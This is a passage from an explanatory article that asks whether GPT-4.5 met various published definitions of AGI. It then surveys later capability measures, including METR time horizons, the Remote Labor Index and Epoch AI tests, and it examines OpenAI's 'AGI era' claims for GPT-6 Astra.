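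Jones and Bergen didn't test o1 or o3-mini in their main studies, so nobody knows whether the models that were best at mathematics in March 2025 could have beaten people in a three-party test. They might have done well with the persona prompt, since LLaMa did. But no single model in that month's results had both a high win rate and top scores in mathematics.

Such a model probably existed by the time the commentary appeared. GPT-5 can reason before it answers, and it won slightly more than half of its 15-minute games.

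### Which definitions of AGI did GPT-4.5 meet?

OpenAI, researchers at Google DeepMind, a group led by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, and ARC Prize have all published definitions of AGI. The table lists them alongside the commentary's definition.

| Definition | What it requires | Did GPT-4.5 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people | No |
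| Google DeepMind, lowest level | At least the ability of an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, next level | At least the ability of a typical skilled adult across such tasks | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The range and proficiency of a well-educated adult in ten cognitive abilities | Almost certainly not |
| ARC Prize | No tasks left that are easy for people but hard for AI | No |
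| The *Nature* commentary | Enough breadth and depth by the standard of an individual person | Arguably |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). GPT-4.5 fell far short of this definition. It failed about two-thirds of the freelance jobs in a field where LLMs were already unusually strong, and OpenAI rated the risk from the model's autonomy as low.

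In 2023, the Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. They put ChatGPT on the lowest level, "emerging AGI", so GPT-4.5 belongs there too. The next level, "competent AGI", requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, and GPT-4.5's record with software and long tasks falls short of that. The researchers considered the Turing test as a criterion and rejected it, partly because it shows how easily people are fooled.

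Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition of AGI in October 2025. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, memory and hearing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The group didn't score GPT-4.5, which would probably have landed between the two. It had no voice mode, so it would probably have lost points for hearing, and its results on the ARC puzzles suggest that it would have earned little for reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

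GPT-4.5 has its best claim to being AGI under the commentary's definition. It knew more science and more languages than almost any individual, wrote well, and could do mathematics that most people can't. The definition doesn't require a system to be good at everything, so weak performance on puzzles doesn't disqualify it. Someone could still reasonably say that GPT-4.5 lacked depth, because it did poorly on problems that were new or took a long time. The commentary sets no exact threshold to settle this.

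None of these definitions requires a machine to pass as human, so the answers in the table would be the same even if GPT-4.5 had lost every game in the San Diego study.

### How far later models have moved

Since March 2025, AI models have become able to complete much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, about 27 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 54 times GPT-4.5's. The comparison is rough because METR had to add new and harder tasks, but it implies that the time horizon doubled about every four months. METR estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

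The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

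Some critics think the time horizons exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Even if that is right, it is an argument about how far the models have come, since real projects were also messier than tests in 2025.

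The Remote Labor Index measures real work more directly. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

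Epoch AI, a research group, tried something similar with tasks from its own work and published the results on 17 November 2026. None of the six recent models it tested met its standard for employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, though.

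An average of 82% is compatible with no task being up to standard, because a report can be mostly good and still need someone to redo part of it. In a five-minute conversation, nobody has to redo the weak parts. The interrogator only decides whether to pick the machine as the human, and a few sentences that seem human are enough.

No Turing-test result reflects the progress made in 2026, because the newest models in the standard three-party tests date from 2025. A higher win rate would be little evidence of whether newer models could do a freelancer's job, and researchers who want to know that now test models on actual freelance work.

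### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he suggested that in a couple of years people would look back and date AGI's creation to about this time, and said that "it might be about this model".

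It is less clear whether this was OpenAI's position. Franzen writes that the company described Astra as likely marking the start of AGI, but Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, says OpenAI wasn't officially calling it AGI.

In an OpenAI video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI said the model could lay out a circuit board, model a car's transmission and draft a tax return, working directly in the same programs people use. The company also reported that Astra had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers and had set records on several tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics.

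This is much better evidence of general ability than a win rate in short chats, because the tasks are varied, difficult and useful. It still doesn't establish AGI by OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A demonstration shows that a model can do a task, but not how often it succeeds or how it compares with a professional. Fried noted that it was not yet clear how well Astra would do such work without critical errors. In results Anthropic published two months later, Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, so professionals did better on roughly four projects out of five.

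Live Science reported that outside researchers also questioned the test scores, saying Astra's records depended on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. As with the persona, a good prompt can reveal an ability that a model really has, but if the score falls sharply without that prompt, users who don't have it shouldn't expect the same performance.
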